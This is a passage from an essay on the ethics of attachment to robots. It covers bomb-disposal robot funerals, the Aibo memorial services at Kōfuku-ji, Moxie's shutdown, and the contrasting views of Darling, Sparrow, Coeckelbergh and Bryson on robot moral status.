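Soldiers in bomb-disposal teams have also held funerals for robots, and in their work attachment to a robot could get people killed. For her doctorate at the University of Washington, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel who regularly used robots. They often gave the robots names and genders. She told PBS NewsHour in *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) that when a robot was disabled, they would say they were angry to lose an important tool, but then add "poor little guy"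 or mention that they had held a funeral for it.

A 22-year-old Army sergeant, whom Carpenter calls Connor, said that his team had named all its robots, mainly to be funny and keep up morale. The team voted on the names. The men slept in their truck beside a robot that the youngest had named Danielle. Then Danielle got blown up, "so obviously she needed to be replaced", Connor says in an extract that Carpenter shared for Holland Michel's interview *The Professor of Robot Love*. The team could evidently be fond of a robot and still send it towards a bomb.

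Carpenter considers such reactions normal, and she found that the operators knew their robots' limitations well. But she worries that attachment will affect decisions and make someone hesitate to use a robot when he should. Her interviews could not measure whether anyone had, though there are some anecdotes. Darling mentions reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save robots, and compares them with First World War conscripts who got hurt trying to rescue horses from a burning building. Atherton repeats this comparison in *Funeral Rituals For Robot Dogs* and also describes a mine-clearing robot that the US Army tested in Arizona. It was built to lose a leg with each mine it set off. A colonel who watched it crawl on called the exercise inhumane, although the robot was there to spare people from losing their legs.

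An Aibo owner risks nothing like this. At A-Fun, the ceremony made the staff less hesitant, so a funeral may help if the danger is that feelings will stop people from using a machine sensibly.

### Sentimentality and self-deception

Sparrow objected to robot dogs in 2002 because he thought owners must systematically deceive themselves about their relationship with a robot pet to get much benefit from it. He argued that companies act wrongly when they encourage this delusion. Grief looks like a clear example of such self-deception. An owner can play with a toy without believing anything about it, but people usually grieve for *someone*, and if no one was ever there, the grief seems to rest on a mistake.

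The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno answers by comparing feelings for robot pets with feelings for fiction. A reader who cries over Anna Karenina only imagines that a woman has died, but her tears are real and nobody thinks her deluded. An Aibo owner may be responding to an imagined dog in much the same way. In 1970, Japanese fans even held a funeral for Tōru Rikiishi, a boxer who had died in the comic *Ashita no Joe*.

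The comparison fits owners who know they are pretending, but it fits the people around Kōfuku-ji less well if White and Katsuno are right that the play there goes beyond "as if". However, Rodogno may not need to explain all of an owner's grief as a response to something imagined. The owner has really lost a thing she lived with for years, along with the routines they shared, and she can be sad about that without pretence, as people are when they sell a family house. Sparrow's charge then applies only to grief on the robot's behalf, over what it suffered or what it will miss.

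Sparrow later made a different argument about character. He held that cruelty to a robot can show vice even if it harms nobody, but that kindness to a robot shows no virtue, because virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding what one is dealing with. If he is right, Darling is too generous when she sees a child hugging a robot as someone "whose first instinct is to be kind." The guests at an Aibo funeral would deserve no credit for taking part, and no blame unless they were deceiving themselves.

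Coeckelbergh replied by asking how much illusion it takes to rule out virtue. Genie Boutchia, the American owner who felt guilty towards an Aibo she knew had no feelings, seems to have been under no illusion. His reply weakens Sparrow's asymmetry for mourners like her. Sparrow could still say that a wise person would direct her kindness to something that can benefit from it. But some of the kindness at the temple goes to people. When A-Fun's employees stand in for absent families and pray over a stranger's robot, they do the stranger a favour, and Sparrow has no reason to deny that this is good of them.

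### Companies that profit from attachment

Darling worries most about what companies might do with people's feelings. She told Kozlov that the danger is "humans exploiting humans" through robots. Selinger gave her an example from the legal scholar Woody Hartzog, whose family has a robot vacuum cleaner named Rocco. Hartzog imagines a later model with a cute face that sputters, coughs, and tells him it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Darling called the problem urgent. She wants consumer protection law to deal with it before designers learn to make such robots compelling.

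A company can also do harm by going out of business. Embodied Inc. made Moxie, a small robot with big eyes and a young boy's voice, to teach children social and emotional skills. When the company ran short of money, it abruptly shut Moxie down, and videos spread of children sobbing and begging someone to save their friend. Embodied sent parents a letter to help explain the loss. It also offered a project called OpenMoxie as a remedy, but Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, dismiss it as damage control because it came at the last minute and required technical skill.

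Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of these children and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants most often blamed the company, but they also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. They divided almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue. One participant was appalled that the developers had programmed a companion to "more or less simulate death". The researchers had picked four clips of children in distress, so the survey doesn't show how most Moxie families coped.

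Sony's withdrawal from Aibo repairs in 2014 was gentler because the old robots did not depend on a company's servers, and A-Fun could keep many of them going. Owners of the 2018 model, which relies on Sony's cloud service, are closer to the Moxie families' position. Atherton expects them to put off their robots' funerals by buying plans that keep the robots running. A company could easily exploit an owner's dread at that stage, well before any priest is involved.

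A funeral can ease the grief when a company abandons a robot, but it doesn't change the company's decision. A manufacturer might even prefer to pay for funerals instead of spare parts. Oberlender and Erel cite research showing that some robot companies already offer funeral services when they cannot make a repair.

### Darling's verdict

Darling has not said outright whether the services at Kōfuku-ji are a good thing, so this account of her verdict is partly inference. She does not think that attachment to a robot is wrong in itself or that people who feel for one are silly. She would probably see no mistake in an owner who knows what Aibo is and still wants a prayer said for it. But she sees little evidence of a link between treating robots well and treating people well, so she could not call the rite good for people's characters.

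Darling's approval would depend on who gains from the mourning and how. A-Fun gains from the services, but donors know that it will take their robots apart. She would object if Sony programmed an Aibo to whimper when its owner's subscription was about to lapse, or if a repair firm told a lonely man that his robot would suffer without a ceremony and then charged him for one.

Evidence that mourners were withdrawing from other people would also count against the rite. Darling expects this fear to prove unfounded, as the old fear about dogs did, but nobody seems to have studied Aibo owners after a funeral to find out.

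## Judging by the cost of moral status: Bryson

Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, worries more than Darling about the time people spend on robots. She thinks people have limited time and attention for social relationships, and that time spent socialising with a machine is often time they could have spent with each other. She does not seem to have commented on the Aibo services, so any view of them attributed to her is an inference from her writing on household robots, weapons and government software.

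### The argument from ownership and design

In the mid-1990s Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Well-educated colleagues who saw it, or only heard about it, told her unprompted that it would be unethical to unplug it. She tells this story in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), where she argues that companies should build and sell robots as servants and not as companions or peers. She took the argument further in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), of which she published a longer version in 2018. Patiency is the condition of being a moral patient. Put together, the two papers argue roughly as follows:

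1. People make robots, and they will own what they make.
2. The makers choose a robot's goals and traits, including whether it can mind anything that happens to it.
3. If people owed robots moral consideration, some care, money and responsibility would go to machines instead of to humans.
4. Humans would gain little in return, and a robot that nobody builds loses nothing.
5. So makers should not build robots to which anyone would owe anything, and nobody should encourage people to think that such robots already exist.

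The second step distinguishes robots from animals. A dog's capacity for pain evolved, and its owner has to accept that capacity. A robot will be distressed by failing to reach a goal only if somebody programs it to be. Bryson says that people can abuse a robot only as they can abuse a car or a piano, by damaging it wastefully.

She gives several examples for the third step. Drivers distracted by Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s, have caused fatal accidents. A customer might spend money that her children or parents need on a robot. Citizens might blame a robot for unnecessary deaths in a war when they should blame a politician. She also describes a railway station where the train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and no staff are there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi.

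Her evidence is also thinnest at this step. She cites Robert Putnam's finding that social ties declined in the twentieth century, but only conjectures that radio, television and computer games caused this by using up people's drive to socialise. She also grants that isolated old people are healthier with a dog, and that strong attachment to a robot may sometimes do more good than harm.

### What kind of mistake she alleges

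Bryson writes that societies could treat robots as moral patients, as they already treat particular books, flags and even concepts. She does not call this incoherent, but asks whether experts on AI should recommend it and who would benefit. Gunkel therefore classes her among those who hold that robots *can* have rights but *should not*.

An Aibo owner who thinks the robot suffered before it broke down is therefore wrong about a fact. A community that gives Aibo moral status while knowing it feels nothing makes, in Bryson's view, a bad choice rather than a factual error. She is more tentative about this second charge, and calls the claim that it would be best to avoid making AI a moral patient "admittedly still open to debate".

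Bryson proposes judging a moral system by whether it is coherent and how little it disturbs existing norms. The Aibo rite does rather well on the second test. Japanese temples already held kuyō for needles and dolls, and extending the practice to robots changes much less than a law on robot rights would.

A dead Aibo is also more like a flag than most of the robots Bryson writes about are. Nobody can shift the blame for a decision onto either one, and neither takes up its owner's time while the children wait for dinner. Most of the harms she lists come from robots that still work, and by the time an Aibo reaches the altar, its owner has already spent that time on it.

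### Three readings of the rite

The service might comfort the owners, show respect for a valued object, or fulfill an obligation to the robot. Bryson's argument applies very differently to each.

Bryson does not object to comfort itself. She writes that some people talk to their plants and others to their doorknobs, and that she does not want to stop anyone naming or petting a robot. She also says that people should spend time and money on robots in proportion to their utility, "but not much more". A broken Aibo is useful only for its parts, so on a strict reading even the incense is an extravagance. However, Bryson also counts the benefits to the person and to anyone else affected. The owner who wrote to A-Fun about feeling relieved that there would be a prayer had only to write a letter and pay the cost of sending a parcel.

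Her view also allows for respect towards objects. She holds that owners owe a robot the same common decency as any other artefact, and that if a robot were a unique work of art, people would owe it what they owe other art. Aibo was a mass-produced toy, but its parts are now scarce. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add that useful artefacts may have "a form of patiency in service of the humans who could benefit". They are discussing office procedures and records, but the remark also fits an Aibo's working parts. In this report's terms, it gives the broken robot indirect moral status, which makes an owner who throws an Aibo away more open to criticism than one who sends it to a funeral and then to a workshop.

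Bryson would reject the third reading. Satō writes in *Remembering AIBO* that owners saw the robots as partners in life, "deserving of a ceremony". If this means that owners owed the robot a farewell, then each of the 150,000 Aibos Sony sold came with a duty that the buyer had not agreed to. An owner who could not afford the postage would have to weigh that duty against what they owed their family. Bryson would blame Sony before she blamed the owner, because she holds that builders must make robots to which their owners have no obligations.

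A single funeral uses few resources, so the third reading matters mainly because the funeral could set a precedent. People who accept that a broken robot has a claim to a prayer may find it harder to deny that a working one has a claim to repairs or company. Bryson gives no evidence that people reason this way, and the Aibo forums suggest that most owners don't.

### What the rite takes from other people

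The service takes up the time of a priest and about fifty other people, many of them A-Fun employees. It may also make other Aibo owners wait for repairs. An AFP report in Neatorama's *In Japan, Robot Dogs Get Funerals* (2015) describes dead Aibos as organ donors, "but only once the proper respects have been paid". The temple held six services between January 2015 and April 2018, or about one every eight months. If A-Fun kept strictly to the rule, a customer might have waited months for a joint from a robot that had not yet had its service. That would be a small case of what Bryson wants to prevent, a person's interests giving way to a machine's. A-Fun may have had enough parts from earlier donors to avoid such delays. And by easing its staff's reluctance, the services have probably made more parts available than they have delayed.

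On Bryson's view, the publicity from the funerals would do greater harm. Norimatsu says the funerals helped persuade Sony to bring Aibo back. If so, they helped bring to market thousands more robots that Sony had designed for people to love.

Bryson's work also suggests asking whether talk of a robot's "death" hides a decision by its manufacturer. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people treat something that cannot answer for its actions as though it could. An Aibo funeral is not strictly an ethics sink, since nobody at Kōfuku-ji blames the robots for breaking down. But many of these robots "died" because Sony had stopped repairing them and making parts, and calling this death can make a business decision look like the natural failure of a body.

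There is little sign that it has misled the mourners. Owners went to A-Fun because Sony had stopped repairing their robots, and both Suzuki and Neatorama mentioned this in their reports on the funerals. The ceremonies probably drew more attention to Sony's decision, but they also left A-Fun, the temple and the owners to deal with its consequences.

Bryson's remedy is to make robots replaceable. She wrote in 2010 that a robot's memory should be backed up continuously elsewhere and its body should be easy to swap for another. Its owner would then know that it could never "die", and nobody would hesitate between saving a human and saving a robot from a burning building. The first Aibos fell short of this, and the 2018 model comes closer only as long as Sony keeps its cloud service running.

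### The word "slave"

Bryson's title has attracted more criticism than her argument. 王 (2026), in *该不该给AI发身份证*, a survey of the debate for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, dates the modern dispute over robot rights to her 2010 chapter and sets out the main objections. Gunkel replies that experiments have shown that people empathize with robots, that nobody can forbid them to, and that bringing back slavery as an institution would damage human society. He also rejects proposals to adapt old slave law so that robots become a third category between persons and things. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object that comparing robots to slaves insults people who were really enslaved. They also oppose robot rights, which they regard as a distraction from the people the AI industry harms, such as the low-paid workers who label its data.

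In the chapter, Bryson explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and that having servants is good only if nobody is dehumanised. For readers who dislike the idea of any servant, she suggested thinking of a robot as an extension of its owner's mind. In a later blog post, she conceded that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history, and said she had dropped the line from her talks. She had assumed everyone agreed that humans cannot be slaves, so that calling robots slaves would plainly mean they were not human. In a February 2021 update, she admitted that the metaphor may now seem "insane", and noted how common it had been in electrical engineering.

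"Slave" was also a bad choice of word, and Bryson could have made the same argument just as well with "tool". Slaves were people whose owners treated them as property, so the comparison invites the suspicion she wanted to dispel, that a robot is someone whose claims its owner denies.

Changing the word does not fully answer Gunkel, who also fears what mastery does to the masters. Bryson calls a version of this worry, the argument from cruelty that Darling took from Kant, the best argument she knows against her own position. She answers that robots should not look like something that deserves empathy. She also complains that Gunkel has overlooked her concern for the machines themselves. She says she protects AI from suffering before it exists by telling builders not to make robots that fear injury or long for higher status.

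### Whether design can prevent attachment

Gunkel's point about empathy gives a practical reason to doubt that a plainer Aibo would have stopped people from mourning. Bryson's colleagues felt for a robot that didn't work, and the Israeli students who switched off a faceless industrial arm said it looked as if it was dying.

Replaceability may not do so either. A jeweller can make an exact copy of a wedding ring, and a widow may still want the one her husband wore. Suppose Sony had offered Koro's owner an identical robot with all of Koro's memories. She might have accepted it gladly, or she might have felt that the dog with the scratched ear was gone. Sony did not design Koro's history with her, although it did make Aibo grow up in stages, which encouraged her to think of the robot as having a history.

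Bryson replies that her aim is more modest. She helped write the *Principles of Robotics*, which a British research council adopted in 2011. The fourth principle says that robots' machine nature should be transparent and that robots should not deceive vulnerable users. The drafters found it the hardest to word, because many toy and therapy robots are meant to give an illusion of life. They decided it was enough if a robot's buyer can find out how its "mind" works, even if only on the internet. People can be moved by a character in a novel and still know that she isn't real, and Bryson wants most healthy adults to be able to do the same with robots.

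Genie Boutchia, who felt guilty towards Aibos she knew had no feelings, meets this standard. But the drafters wanted enough people to stay informed to prevent gross exploitation, and an informed population can still include a lonely man who is sure his Aibo is in pain. Bryson relies on neighbours and relatives to remind such people of the facts, as they might remind someone who talks to doorknobs, but the man most likely to be mistaken may have nobody to remind him. A funeral at which everyone prays for the robot could confirm his belief, unless the priest tells him, as Ōi told Satō, that Aibo is a machine without feelings.

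### Her statements since 2025

In recent work, Schmitz and Bryson give a sharper reply to Coeckelbergh than the charge of relativism. They accept that his relational approach may be the best description of how people now attribute moral status to AI, but they object to using it as a guide to how people should. People's responses depend heavily on how a company designs its product, so a society that followed those responses might grant moral status according to "the effectiveness of a corporate advertising budget".

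This is a serious problem for anyone who would base Koro's standing on its owner's affection, since Sony built Aibo to win that affection. It explains the funerals less convincingly, because by the first one Sony had not sold an Aibo for nearly nine years, and the owners' attachment had outlasted the company's interest in encouraging it.

Bryson has become firmer about artificial suffering. In 2016 she was willing to stay agnostic about whether AI has inner experience, as long as nobody built it to suffer. In *Artificial consciousness emotions dreaming and ethics*, an undated page on her website that discusses ChatGPT, she says that artificial suffering "isn't really a coherent notion". A designer can add a simulated emotion to a robot or take it out, whereas an animal in pain cannot simply remove the pain. She is willing to say that some robots have consciousness or emotions in the loose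 sense in which they have hands and feet, but denies that this changes their moral status.

Her 2026 publications are about other matters. *Posts in 2026* (Bryson, 2026) summarises two chapters, one on keeping humans accountable when governments use AI and the other on human control of military systems. The Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026) also presents the second chapter as an argument about oversight. Neither summary suggests that she has changed her mind about moral status. Since 2010 she has given up the word "slave" and shifted her attention from robots in the home to AI in government, but she still holds that humans should not owe anything to their machines or use them to avoid responsibility.

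### Bryson's likely verdict

Bryson would probably tolerate the Aibo funerals, though less warmly than Darling. She could accept a short service that consoles owners and lets other people use the parts, as long as those attending know what an Aibo is. She would object if the temple taught that robots deserve a funeral, or if Sony began to use the ceremonies to sell new robots. She would mainly criticize Sony, which designed a robot to grow up in its owner's home and later left owners no way to have it repaired except with parts from other Aibos.
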